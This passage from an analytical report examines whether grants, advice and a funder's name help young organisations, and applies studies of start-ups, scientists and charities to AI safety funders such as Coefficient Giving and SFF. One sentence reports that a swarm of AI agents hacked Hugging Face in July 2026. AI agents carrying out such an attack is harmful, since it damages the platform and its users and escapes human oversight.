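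The date of the final survey could change the conclusion. A survey of the Sri Lankan women after eight months would have supported training with grants, while one two years later would have found no effect. In Accra, income in the consulting group was 26 cedis a month below the control group's after about six months, then recovered as the tailors dropped their new habits. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee collected most of their results once, between about one and five years after firms entered, so they could have missed a short-lived effect of the cash.

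The studies measure success differently. The trials in Ghana and Sri Lanka mostly measured what people earned or owned, while the best results in Chile were in fundraising, which publicity alone might improve. If the Chilean researchers had been able to measure profits precisely, the school might have looked much less impressive.

### What carries over to a research organisation

Start-Up Chile most closely resembles an AI safety funder such as BlueDot Impact, whose seed grants also go to founders who must soon find more money. The consultants in Accra mostly taught bookkeeping, pricing and customer service. This is similar to the help a grantmaker gives with budgets or hiring, but very different from advising on whether an experiment is worth running. The trials are therefore weak evidence about scientific advice, which could do more good or more harm than business advice.

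The experimenting probably does carry over to AI safety. A researcher who has written good papers alone may not know whether they can manage ten people, and a grant may be the only way to find out. If most attempts fail and a few succeed spectacularly, a funder should care more about the best outcomes than the typical one. A trial with 40 groups in each arm could easily miss those rare successes.

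Research groups have a harder time learning from these experiments because they have no profits to show when something isn't working. A tailor who follows bad advice sees her income fall and stops. Suppose an adviser persuades a safety group to switch from studying how models work internally to testing what they can do. The group may publish just as many papers, and nobody may know for years whether the new ones are more useful. Bad advice could therefore last much longer than it did in Accra, and the group might also abandon good advice before it had produced results. Even the tailors' income was difficult to measure, so the researchers recorded it every other day for a month to check that people were reporting it accurately, and there is no equivalent check on the value of a research agenda.

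A tailor can also use advice without a grant, since her customers keep the business going, but most AI safety groups have no customers. If a funder offered a new group advice but no money, and nobody else paid its salaries, the group might soon close. Money and advice would then look strongly complementary simply because groups without money had closed.

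## Whether one grant persuades other funders

A new AI safety group usually needs a second grant within a year or two of its first. If the second funder gives partly because the first one did, the first grant gave the group credibility as well as money. But follow-on funding can also come because the first grant paid for good work, because groups that win once apply more often, or because a funder's rules favour groups that already have a grant. We can't distinguish between these explanations using only a list of who funded whom.

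### What a grant tells the next funder

Suppose 100 groups apply to a funder, and 20 of them are strong. Its reviewers back 60% of the strong groups and 10% of the weak ones, so they make 12 grants to strong groups and 8 to weak ones. For someone who knows nothing else about a group, learning that it won a grant raises the chance that it is strong from 20% to 60% (12 out of 20). Learning that it was turned down lowers the chance to 10%, because 8 of the 80 rejected groups are strong.

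Suppose a second funder, just as good at judging groups, reviews the 20 winners without knowing what the first decided. On average it backs 7.2 of the 12 strong groups and 0.8 of the 8 weak ones, so 90% of the groups with both grants are strong. If the second funder copies the first, it backs all 20, and the share of strong groups stays at 60%.

| What an outsider knows about a group | Chance that it is strong |
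|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| One funder refused it | 10% |
| One funder backed it | 60% |
| One funder backed it and another, judging independently, refused | 40% |
| Two funders backed it, judging independently | 90% |
| Two funders backed it, but the second always copies the first | 60% |
| Two funders backed it, and the second copies half the time | 69% |

People learn less from a grant to a group they already trust. If they thought the group had an 80% chance of being strong, one grant would raise that to only 96%. To persuade another donor, a grant also has to change that donor's decision. With a less trusted group, one grant could be enough for a donor who wants at least a 50% chance that the group is strong, but not for one who wants 70%. A donor who investigates thoroughly may learn so much that the earlier grant hardly matters.

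Other funders may also give less because the group needs less. Suppose a group needs $1 million and a second funder would have given it $500,000. If the first funder gives $600,000, the second needs to give only $400,000. The group ends up with $500,000 more than it would have had, and the first grant has crowded out $100,000 of the second funder's money. This can happen even if the second funder now thinks more highly of the group.

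### Energy start-ups and venture capital

In *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014; later version published in 2017), Howell studied small American firms that applied to the Department of Energy for research grants. The first-stage grants, now $150,000, pay for about nine months of work to show that a technology can succeed. Officials rank an average of about ten applicants in each competition, and a separate office decides how many to fund, usually one or two. The officials don't know where the cut-off will fall, so Howell could compare firms just above it with firms just below it.

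A grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. More than two-thirds of the increase came within two years. The effect was largest for the youngest firms, for new technologies such as solar and wind, and when venture capital was scarce. Winners did not seem to take investors away from unsuccessful applicants.

Howell considers three explanations. Investors might have taken the award as a sign of quality. The firm might have become a better investment simply because it had more cash. Or it might have used the money to build and test a prototype, which showed investors that the technology worked. She thinks prototypes are the most likely explanation.

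Her main argument against certification is that the officials' rankings, which investors never see, did not predict success among firms with the same grant result. The officials apparently could not recognise good firms, so a rational investor would learn nothing from their choice. Howell also interviewed about thirty venture capitalists, and nearly all of them thought the grants had no value as certification. If extra cash were enough to attract investors, the larger second grant of $1 million, which firms could apply for later, should have helped more than the first. It had little or no effect on their chance of getting venture capital.

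This is a good case for prototypes, but Howell accepts that she can't rule out certification. The rankings show how much investors should learn from an award, but investors may trust it more than they should. They may also be reluctant to admit that they follow the government's lead. The $1 million grants don't help to distinguish the two explanations, because only firms that had already won the first grant could apply for them. By then, investors had seen both the early test results and the department's approval.

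Oscilla Power, a wave-energy firm in Seattle, won its first grant in May 2011 and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November. Its chief executive told Howell that the testing had helped to raise the money and that the award had not worked as certification. However, the investors committed after six months, three months before a typical project of this kind would have finished. They may have seen convincing early results, but the award itself may also have influenced them.

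An earlier study of the same federal programme, Josh Lerner's *The Government as Venture Capitalist* (2000), supports the certification explanation. It found that firms with awards from the programme's first few years grew faster over the next decade than similar firms without them, but that firms with several awards did no better than firms with one. If the money had caused the growth, further awards should have increased it, whereas one award could be enough to impress investors. But Lerner relied on matching winners with similar firms, so some of the difference may be because the programme chose firms that would have grown faster anyway. Howell points out that Scott Wallsten used data from the same period and concluded that the awards had crowded out private money. Her own comparison is more convincing than either study because it deals with selection much better.

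### A certificate without the money

The European Union's Seal of Excellence allows a more direct test, because it gives firms an endorsement without a grant. Santoleri and colleagues examined 176 competitions from 2014 to 2017, in which 14,904 applications led to 719 grants averaging €1.6 million. Four experts independently score each proposal. Those with at least 12 points out of 15 qualify for funding, but the budget covers only the best of them. The firms behind the rest get the seal, which is meant to help them find money elsewhere.

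The researchers estimated the effect of a grant by comparing firms on either side of the funding line. They estimated the effect of the seal by comparing firms on either side of the 12-point line, leaving out the grant winners.

| Outcome | Effect of a grant | Effect of the seal, among all unfunded applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of raising private equity (average 4%) | Up 7 to 12 points | Down 0.1 points (not significant) |
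| Patents, weighted by citations | Up 15–31% | Up 3% (not significant) |
| Total assets | Up 48–56% | Up 3% (not significant) |
| Employees | Up 24–33% | Up 2% (not significant) |
| Revenue | Up 28–48%, but imprecise | Up 8%, but not significant close to the line |
| Chance of failing by 2019 (average 6%) | Down 4 to 7 points | Down 1 point (weak evidence) |

Private equity here means money from investors who buy shares in unlisted firms. The 95% interval for the seal's effect on private equity runs from about −1.5 to +1.3 percentage points, so the seal almost certainly did far less than a grant. Among firms within ten places of the 12-point line, the interval is wider, from −3.7 to +2.5 percentage points, so it doesn't rule out an increase from 4% to 6%, which would be valuable to a young firm.

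The two groups differed before the competitions. The appendices to Santoleri's *The effects of R&D grants* show that seal holders as a whole had about a quarter more citation-weighted patents than the other losers. Among firms within ten places of the line, this gap was small and statistically insignificant, but the seal holders had around 37% less revenue and a fifth fewer employees. The researchers adjusted for each firm's earlier results, which should remove much of the problem. If smaller firms find it harder to attract investors, though, the narrower comparison could hide a modest benefit.

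Investors may also not have known about the seal. Santoleri thinks this is unlikely, because the EU published the holders' names, an online platform run by France's public investment bank listed them, and many of them pitched at events for investors. One Portuguese venture fund mentions a seal on its website, and more than a dozen firms advertised theirs. These examples show that an interested investor could easily find out about the seal, but with about 4,900 seals in the sample, they don't show that most investors knew about it. A survey asking investors whether they had heard of the seal would be better evidence.

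Even investors who knew about the seal may not have been impressed, because about 44% of the applications in the sample earned one, while only 4% won a grant. Suppose one applicant in five is strong, and the experts approve 80% of the strong applicants and 35% of the weak ones. They would approve 44% of all applicants, but only 36% of those approved would be strong. If 12% of the strong applicants and 2% of the weak ones won grants, 4% of all applicants would win, and 60% of the winners would be strong. A grant could therefore be a much better sign of quality than a seal from the same experts.

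However, the experts may not be able to make such fine distinctions. Santoleri and colleagues found that, among grant winners and seal holders, a firm's rank did not predict whether it would raise private equity. The European Court of Auditors' audit of the programme, *The SME Instrument in action* (2020), reports that evaluators had 2.4 hours to assess a 30-page proposal, but those who answered the auditors' survey said they needed 5.1 hours on average.

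### What else could explain the investors' interest

Nearly all the firms just below the funding line held the seal. The experts had approved the firms on both sides of the line, so the winners' advantage came from the money and anything investors inferred from a grant that they couldn't infer from the seal. Advice could also have contributed, because winners were entitled to 12 days of coaching and could go to events with investors, but it probably explains little of the advantage. The European Court of Auditors found that only 12–40% of the grantees it surveyed had used each of the other support services, and some of these services began only at the end of 2017.

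Santoleri's appendices contain two more tests of whether the money or the endorsement mattered. One looks at timing: private equity increased only two years after the competition, and patents increased before that. If investors were responding to the announcement, some should have invested sooner.

The other is the size of the grant. If the money matters, a large grant should achieve more than a small one, but it might be no more impressive as an endorsement. Large grants raised patents by about 26% and small ones by about 13%, and the gap for revenue was similar in proportion. The researchers take this as evidence that the money itself matters. But the effects on private equity were almost the same, at 8.4 points for large grants and 7.2 for small ones, which by the researchers' reasoning is what an endorsement would produce. The estimates are imprecise, and a small grant may be enough to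 pay for a convincing prototype. Even so, the case against an endorsement effect is weaker for follow-on funding than for the firms' other results.

The study also leaves out most of the funders who resemble an AI safety foundation. The EU hoped the seal would persuade national and regional governments as well as private investors, but the researchers had no consistent data on grants from those governments. If many seal holders had won large public grants, their patents and staff numbers should have grown, so either few won grants or the grants were small.

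The auditors were more positive, and concluded that the EU's name helps firms attract investment. In their survey, 78% of grantees said the grant had helped them raise more money. But this figure reflects everything the grant provided, not just the EU's name, because a grantee who raised money after using the grant to build a product would also say it had helped. In the same survey, 36% thought private investors could have funded their project, and 17% said they could have paid for it themselves. So some of the EU's money may have replaced private money at the start, even if it attracted more later.

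### Certificates that come with credit

Certification looks more effective in programmes that also make borrowing easier. Portugal gives selected small firms a certificate of good credit and access to government-guaranteed loans. These firms invested and hired more than other firms, mostly during the financial crisis. A bank might lend to a certified firm because it trusts the certificate, or because the government would cover part of any loss. The certificate has two levels, and reaching the higher one seems mainly to have raised sales after the crisis. Customers may therefore have paid more attention to the rating than lenders did.

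*A beacon in the night* compares 488 Spanish firms that borrowed from a government agency with 719 similar firms that did not. The borrowers had 31.5% more debt from outside lenders. The gap was larger for small and high-technology firms, which banks find hard to judge, so the banks may have been relying on the agency's opinion. But if a firm fails, the agency's loans are repaid only after ordinary debts, which protects banks from some losses even if they ignore the agency's opinion. The agency may also have chosen firms that were about to borrow and expand anyway. Santoleri found no sign that the EU grants increased firms' debt relative to their assets.

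Lauren Lanahan and Daniel Armanios, in *Does More Certification Always Benefit a Venture?* (2018), argue that repeated certificates can be redundant or even harmful. The calculation predicts redundancy if the same reviewers, or reviewers with the same tastes, make both decisions. Repeated small grants might also lead investors to ask why a firm still depends on them. Seven companies in Howell's data had each applied more than 50 times. Santoleri and colleagues checked whether including repeat holders in the data had masked a benefit of the first seal, but found no clear effect among first-time holders either.

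### Later grants for scientists

In science, the next funder is another grant panel rather than an investor looking for profit. *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared Dutch researchers who narrowly won an early-career grant soon after their doctorates with those who narrowly missed one. The winners raised more than twice as much research money over the next eight years. Bol and his colleagues found no evidence that this was because the first grant had helped the winners do better work. They suggest that reviewers treated the grant itself as an achievement, which would be an effect of credibility.

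Part of the gap arose because people who missed the first grant applied less often for later ones. RoRI found the same pattern in a much larger study. Suppose 60% of the narrow winners and 40% of the narrow losers apply for another grant, and reviewers accept one application in five from each group. Then 12% of the winners and 8% of the losers get a second grant, although the reviewers treat both groups identically. An encouraging letter to the best rejected applicants might therefore close some of the gap at almost no cost.

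The later competitions in the Dutch study included the next stage of the same national scheme. A funder may trust its own earlier decision more than another funder would.

### Donors to charities

Naming a famous funder seems to persuade ordinary donors. *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations to Fund Public Goods?* (2020) describes two experiments that Dean Karlan and John List ran with a poverty charity. In the first, some past donors received a letter announcing that the Gates Foundation would match their gifts, and others received a letter that mentioned no match. The letter announcing the match raised more money, but the increase could have come from the foundation's name, the matching money, or both.

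The second experiment separated the effect of the funder's name from the effect of the match. The charity wrote to people who had never given to it and offered them all a match, but only some of the letters named the Gates Foundation as the matching donor. Naming the foundation brought in more and larger gifts, and the difference lasted after the match ended. This is strong evidence that credibility can attract money by itself. However, these people were deciding whether to make a small gift, so few of them would have investigated the charity. A professional grantmaker with weeks to study a proposal has less need to rely on a famous funder's name.

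Grants can also reduce donations without changing what donors think. In *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (2011), James Andreoni and Abigail Payne estimated that government grants to American charities crowded out private giving by about 75%, almost entirely because the charities cut back on fundraising after they got the grant. *Do Grants to Charities Crowd Out Other Income?* (2014), by Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith, compared British charities that had won grants from lottery money with unsuccessful applicants. It found that the grants did not crowd out other income overall, and that small charities went on benefiting for several years.

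An AI safety group could easily behave like the American charities. If its founder stops looking for donors after winning a three-year grant, its other income will fall even though no donor has refused it. A funder that wants its grant to attract other donors could ask the group to keep applying elsewhere, but the founder would then have less time for research.

### Funders who know one another

In the calculation, a second approval counts for a lot only if it is independent, and AI safety funders often share donors and reviewers. According to Manifund, fifteen people have agreed to evaluate applications for Lightcone Commons, which advises several donors at once. Five of them, including its founder Oliver Habryka, were also on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list of people who can approve its fast grants. Another of the fifteen, Lowe Lundin, runs the Transformative AI Fund. If a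 group has grants from all three funders, the same person may have supported it more than once.

Funders can also copy one another without meaning to. If two funders ask the same senior researcher about a group and that researcher is wrong, both will be misled. As the table shows, a second grant from a funder that copies half the time raises the chance that a group is strong from 60% to only 69%. A new donor who assumed the two decisions were independent would put the chance at 90%.

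Close contact between funders also helps, because one grantmaker can ask another why they backed a group and what worried them. That is more useful than knowing only that they gave it money. But established funders who already know most of the groups will learn little from a public announcement of a grant. The credibility a grant brings probably matters more to donors new to the field.

New donors should not assume that a group without a grant was refused one. Coefficient finds most of its grantees through its own research, so it may never have considered a group that it doesn't fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list can also mislead donors. Manifund reports that in the fund's main 2026 round, the company that administers the process did not go ahead with some grants that the evaluators had recommended.

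Some follow-on funding comes from an agreement rather than persuasion. Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons on condition that other funders provided another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also arranges pledges to match what a group raises elsewhere, for example at two to one. It hopes these pledges will encourage other donors and make its grantees less dependent on it. A donor who responds to such an offer may be attracted by Tallinn's judgement or by the extra money, as in the first Gates experiment.

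### Speculation Grants

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a first grant can lead to a second without changing anyone's opinion of the group, because a group must get a Speculation Grant to be guaranteed consideration in the main round. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025) explains that about 40 people, called Speculators, can approve these grants from Tallinn's money, typically with a budget of $400,000 each. They can decide within a week, whereas a main round takes six to eight months.

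Recommenders, who recommend grants in the main round, must at least skim every application that has a Speculation Grant. They don't have to evaluate the others. Any Recommender can add an application without a Speculation Grant to the round, but they rarely do. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant. Very few groups therefore get into the round without one, but the figure doesn't show how many groups with one win more money.

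Suppose two groups are equally good, and the Recommenders would fund 30% of applications like theirs if they evaluated them. The group with a Speculation Grant is eligible for evaluation, so it has a 30% chance of more money. If the other group has a 5% chance of a Recommender adding its application, its chance of funding is 1.5%. The gap of 28.5 percentage points comes entirely from the eligibility rule, but someone who saw only the grants might think the Speculation Grant had persuaded the Recommenders.

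The Survival and Flourishing Fund warns applicants that a Speculation Grant can hurt their reputation if the Recommenders in the main round judge it a poor choice, and can improve it if they judge it a good one. The future budget of the Speculator who made the grant also depends on this judgement. In the fund's example, a Speculator with $200,000 gives away $50,000, the Recommenders value the grant highly, and the Speculator ends up with $249,000.

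This gives Speculators a good reason to choose carefully. But a Speculator who wants a larger budget has an incentive to back groups the Recommenders will like, even if the Recommenders are wrong about them. When the main round then funds those groups, the Speculator may have predicted the decision without influencing it. This is another selection effect, and it makes a Speculation Grant followed by a main-round grant weaker evidence of quality than two independent approvals.

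The fund also subtracts the Speculation Grant from the main-round grant. If a group has received $50,000 and is then recommended for $200,000 in the main round, it gets another $150,000. If it is recommended for only $30,000, it keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing more. A group that would have won $200,000 anyway receives the same total, but gets $50,000 of it months earlier. Its follow-on funding is therefore $150,000, not $200,000.

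The deadlines could help to separate the effect of a guaranteed place in a funding round from the effect of the endorsement. In 2026, Speculators had until 6 May to approve grants that would count for the main round. A group approved on 7 May could get the same money and endorsement, but would be guaranteed a place only in a later round. Comparing groups approved before and after the deadline would show how much a place in the main round was worth, unless Speculators had hurried to approve their favourites in time.

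## What a funder's name does with recruits, researchers and the public

A grant can also change how people who give no money see a group. A job seeker may prefer an employer that Coefficient Giving backs because the salary looks safer. An official who thinks fears about AI are exaggerated may trust the same employer less because of that backing. A famous donor could therefore bring a group more applicants but reduce its influence with other audiences.

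### Job seekers

The best evidence that a funder's name attracts staff comes from the experiment on the jobs site AngelList. From 5 February to 7 April 2020, AngelList added small badges to some search results. One badge marked companies backed by any of 23 leading venture capital firms. It identified the investor by a successful company it had backed earlier, so a company backed by Kleiner Perkins carried the words "Same Investor as Amazon". The investor's name appeared when a user hovered over the badge. A second badge marked companies that had raised money in the past six months.

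AngelList randomly assigned badges by user. Each user had a 50% chance of seeing investor badges and, separately, a 50% chance of seeing "recently funded" badges. Users assigned to see investor badges saw one on every company that qualified, and everyone else saw the same companies without them. *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?* uses the searches of 8,187 job seekers in the United States to compare how people reacted to the same company with and without the investor badge.

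The investor badge increased clicks for more information by 26%, started applications by 35% and submitted applications by 67%, relative to the average rates for well-backed companies. On average, a well-backed company received only a little over four applications for every 1,000 times it appeared in a search, and the badge added about three.

The "recently funded" badge had no significant effect. This suggests that the investor badge did more than draw attention, and that job seekers cared more about who had invested in a company than about whether it had raised money recently. But only about 2% of search results showed the "recently funded" badge, compared with 7% for the investor badge, so a modest effect would have been harder to detect.

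A famous investor helped young companies most. The badge raised the chance of a click by 0.94 percentage points for early-stage companies and by 0.33 points for later ones, probably because job seekers had less other information about new companies. The effect was also stronger among people in San Francisco, New York and Boston, who are more likely to know the investors. A new AI safety group might benefit in the same way, but only with applicants who have heard of its funder.

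The extra applicants seem to have been as good as the rest. Experienced people and graduates of leading universities responded about as strongly as others, and companies were no less likely to ask for an introduction to applicants who had seen the badge. AngelList couldn't see who was hired, though, and the experiment didn't measure whether the companies did better. It also didn't show whether users applied for more jobs in total or just different ones, which matters when AI safety groups compete for the same applicants.

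Job seekers may have responded because they thought top investors pick good companies, or because they thought these investors make companies better. One user told AngelList, "I kind of judge a startup by who their investors are", which fits either explanation. If people expect a famous funder to help its grantees, some of its credibility comes from its reputation for good advice, and it might slowly lose that credibility if it stopped advising them.

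The mention of Amazon or Facebook may also have impressed people. In a separate survey of 300 people, 92% understood that the badge referred to a shared investor, but they might have found the association attractive anyway. When different investors' badges named the same company, users still responded differently to them, which suggests that some checked who the investor was. A new AI safety funder with no well-known grantees would have less to show applicants.

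### Other researchers

Scientists should be harder to impress than job seekers because they can read a paper and judge it for themselves. Azoulay and colleagues tested this in their study of Howard Hughes investigators, using papers the investigators had published before their appointments. They paired 3,636 of these papers with papers by scientists who had won early-career prizes. The papers in each pair appeared in the same journal and year, had a similar number of authors and had collected citations at nearly the same rate until the year before the appointment.

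MIT News reports that the appointments raised citations by 12% overall, which Azoulay described as not "overwhelming". An earlier version of the study found that most of the benefit went to papers published in the year before the appointment. Over the next ten years, those papers averaged 24 more citations than the matched papers, which averaged 68.

Among these recent papers, less-cited scientists gained about 2.9 citations a year per paper, while those already well cited gained only 0.3. The effect was about twice as large in less prestigious journals as in leading ones, and larger for papers on new topics. As in the AngelList result, a respected name made the most difference where people had little other evidence of quality.

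The result for recent papers has a weakness, however, because a paper that has been out for only a few months has few citations, and two papers with similar records may differ a lot in quality. The Howard Hughes judges may have recognised that a candidate's latest paper was unusually important, and such a paper would have collected more citations even without the award. Azoulay and colleagues found that the extra citations did not come disproportionately from the scientific elite, from which the institute recruits its judges. This makes it unlikely that the judges produced the effect by citing the papers themselves, but they may still have been good at spotting important work.

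The study also shows that the effect of prestige is easy to overestimate. When the researchers instead compared papers written after the appointments, and matched them mainly on the scientists' earlier success, the investigators' papers had a clear lead in citations. Requiring both papers in a pair to come from the same journal removed more than a third of that lead. Some of the lead was therefore probably due to better work, which the institute's money may have helped to produce.

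A well-known grant is therefore most likely to help an AI safety researcher with a recent paper on an unfamiliar topic, before others have had time to judge it for themselves. It would probably do little for a researcher whose work people in the field already read.

### When the funder has a stake in the result

A funder's name can also make people trust research less. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) asked 269 American doctors to read summaries of trials of three made-up drugs. The researchers randomly varied how good each trial's methods were and whether the summary named a large drug company, the NIH or nobody as the funder.

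The doctors recognised the better methods. But they had less confidence in company-funded trials, thought them less rigorous than other trials with the same methods, and were less willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them. Compared with mentioning no funder, naming a company reduced the odds of a higher rating by 37% for rigour and 29% for confidence. According to NEJM Clinician, the doctors had the most confidence in trials funded by the NIH.

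The company's name may not explain all of this, because the same summaries also disclosed the lead author's financial ties to it. The doctors also knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). That may have made them more suspicious than in their normal reading.

In two later trials, researchers hid the purpose from the doctors and found much less distrust. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) used summaries of 75 real trials funded by drug companies, with the names of the drugs and authors disguised. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) used a made-up trial of an antipsychotic drug.

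| Trial | Readers | Did they know the purpose? | Effect of disclosing company funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kesselheim and colleagues | 269 American internists | Yes | Lower ratings for rigour and confidence |
| Buffel du Vaure and colleagues | 354 French GPs | No | Confidence up 0.2 points out of 10 (95% interval from −0.6 to +1.0) |
| Tijdink and colleagues | 395 Dutch psychiatrists | No | Credibility down 0.1 points out of 10 (from −0.5 to +0.3) |

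In the French trial, confidence was 0.4 points lower when the authors' ties to the company were also disclosed, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned the trial to detect only large effects, so it doesn't rule out a modest loss of trust.

When the Dutch psychiatrists were asked later how far they agreed that a drug company can influence a study's results, they gave an average score of 8 out of 10. Yet the company's name did not significantly change how they rated the trial. A survey asking officials whether they distrust AI research paid for by AI companies could therefore overstate how much the funding affects their reading. But if a journalist or a political opponent draws attention to a donor, readers will be more like the American doctors, who knew that funding was the issue.

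Doctors disagree about whether this distrust is reasonable. The editor of the journal that published the American study argued that doctors should judge a trial by its full report. The doctor who defended the sceptics replied that even a full report can hide choices that favour a drug, such as swapping the main outcome for one with a larger effect. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* accepts that some distrust could be rational, but points out that examples of misconduct by companies don't show how much more common misconduct is in company research than in other research.

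The same reasoning applies to an evaluation of an AI model. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is safe. An independent evaluator passes 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, so a pass raises the reader's estimate to 82%. If the developer pays the evaluator, who then passes 95% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones, a pass raises the estimate to only 61%. A failure lowers it to 11% in both cases, so the payment makes a pass less believable but not a failure.

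Someone who suspects that AI safety donors want to hear about danger would instead doubt an alarming result from a group funded by Coefficient Giving, and might find a reassuring result from the same group especially convincing.

### How AI safety funders protect their independence

Coefficient Giving is trying to avoid a financial interest in companies that its policy grants might affect. According to Manifund, Coefficient described a policy in October 2026 under which it and Good Ventures, the foundation that Moskovitz and Tuna started, will by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets. The charity says Coefficient expects to make hundreds of millions of dollars of these investments by the end of 2027, although the shares' value is uncertain.

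This deals with the most obvious conflict of interest. A smaller one may remain, because Coefficient already funds the Against Malaria Foundation. If the shares rise in value, they could pay for nets that Coefficient would otherwise have bought, leaving it more money for other causes.

Coefficient Giving also prohibits its staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list. It lets them join grantees' boards under certain conditions, but encourages them to consider attending as observers or giving detailed feedback instead. This makes board seats like Karnofsky's at OpenAI less likely. But observers can't vote, so the policy may give Coefficient some independence while weakening its oversight.

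The Astralis Foundation chooses its donors more strictly. Manifund reports that Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. It has well over a dozen donors in several countries, and none dominates. Astralis is considering whether to fund oversight of AI companies, and a group doing that work would be easier to trust if none of its money came from the companies it was watching.

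Refusing this money may mean giving up larger sums in future. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable wealth. If donors gave away a tenth of it each year, that would be roughly $40 billion, though much of this would go to causes other than AI safety. Smith expects Coefficient, "a favorite of Anthropic executives", and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main routes for this money.

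The Next Web argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on wealth from those same companies, whether it arrives as founders' shares, employees' shares or corporate grants. This worry is reasonable for the next few years, but it fits Coefficient's past less well, because most of the money Coefficient has given away came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. Former employees who have sold all their shares also have much less reason to protect a company than the company itself does.

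A company can also support independent research by giving to a fund that someone else runs. In February 2026, OpenAI added £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, which the British government's AI Security Institute leads. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the fund at over £27 million and lists Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the other backers. OpenAI's share is about a fifth, so it has less power over the fund than a sole donor would. Researchers also get the money through a government body, which may reassure people who would distrust a grant directly from OpenAI.

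The arrangement still leaves some reasons for suspicion. The institute may want OpenAI to give again, even if OpenAI never comments on a proposal. The fund's advisory board includes Bengio, Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, and a researcher from Google DeepMind. People from AI companies may be good judges of which alignment research is useful, but their presence could put off readers who worry about the industry's influence. OpenAI benefits from the association too, since a deputy prime minister calls its support "invaluable" in the announcement.

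### Criticism of groups for their donors

Many of Coefficient's early staff were sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to help others. Smith writes that this gave Coefficient an early start on AI safety, but also made it a target for people in the AI industry who think fears about safety are overblown.

Berger told Smith that the effective altruist label has "a lot of baggage" and that its reputation has been damaged many times. He still defends the aim of using reason and evidence to help others, and says that many of Coefficient's staff come from outside the movement. But he confirmed that Coefficient funds much of the movement's infrastructure, so he can't credibly present Coefficient as unconnected to it.

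Smith also asked about the impression that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger rejected the description, saying that Coefficient doesn't have the same personal stake in the rivalry between the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI. He added that it shares notes with the OpenAI Foundation, which works on some of the same problems and has hired one of his colleagues. This is some evidence of good relations with both sides, but a funder expecting large gifts from Anthropic's staff might still hesitate to support work that would hurt Anthropic.

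Another criticism is that this kind of philanthropy neglects the American democracy that made its donors' fortunes possible. Berger replied that Coefficient does spend money on the United States, but that other causes have fewer donors.

It is hard to tell how much this criticism affects grantees. Coefficient helped Redwood Research get started and gave it $36 million in November 2025. After a swarm of AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood was one of the two main groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse the attack. Redwood's main donor evidently did not put OpenAI off. But OpenAI could judge Redwood's technical skill for itself, whereas a politician with no technical background might pay more attention to who funds Redwood.

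Critics may also dislike a group's conclusions more than its donors. Someone who thinks AI safety fears are overblown would probably object to a report calling for strict regulation even if a small unknown foundation had paid for it. The donor's name accounts only for the trust that the group lost but would have kept with a different funder. Keeping a grant private, as Coefficient sometimes does, might avoid this loss of trust. But if a journalist later discovers the grant, the secrecy may look worse than the grant would have.

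### When a grantee hurts the funder's reputation

Grantees can also damage a funder's name. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced the recommendations from its main 2026 round on 30 September. Manifund reports that three days later SFF publicly withdrew its recommendation to fund the alignment researcher John Wentworth. SFF said it had become aware of public statements by him that were "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He had already received a Speculation Grant, but the donors would not pay the rest.

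The fund cited his statements, not the quality of his research, as its reason for withdrawing the recommendation. It apparently thought people would see a grant as approval of the recipient's public conduct as well as their work. The withdrawal made the fund's disapproval clear, but it also drew attention to its earlier recommendation. Other grantees may now worry that they could lose their funding over something they say in public.

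A public withdrawal is probably worse for the recipient than an ordinary rejection, which outsiders rarely hear about. After a withdrawal, every other funder can see that something went wrong, and a donor who would have liked the research may decide it is too risky to support.

The company that runs the fund's grant process now says it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public discussion of AI. In 2026 it set up a panel of nine outside organisations, including the Center for AI Safety and the Foundation for American Innovation, to comment on grants whose possible harms were in dispute. It asked them to review 30–35 proposals and give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain. The panel can't approve or veto a grant.

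Outside opinions could help the fund notice a problem before it announces a grant. They could also make the fund too cautious, especially if an organisation on the panel dislikes an applicant's politics or competes with the applicant for money. If the fund starts turning down good researchers because they are controversial, other donors should treat its refusals as weaker evidence of poor work.

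## What AI safety grant records show and how they could be tested

AI safety funders usually defend their grants by naming a grantee that did well. The best-known examples include MATS, the research group Timaeus and the organisations that Halcyon Futures helped to start. All received early support, then grew rapidly or received much larger sums. How much credit the early support deserves depends on what would have happened without it, and on how many similar grants led nowhere.

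### The first grants to MATS

Berger's letter dates Coefficient's first grant to MATS, of $250,000, to 2019, but the earliest grants whose records mention MATS are three totalling $195,000, which Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* places after May 2021. They went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a non-profit that was working with the Stanford group on the programme. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* dates the support before the second cohort to November 2021, and this is probably the same money.

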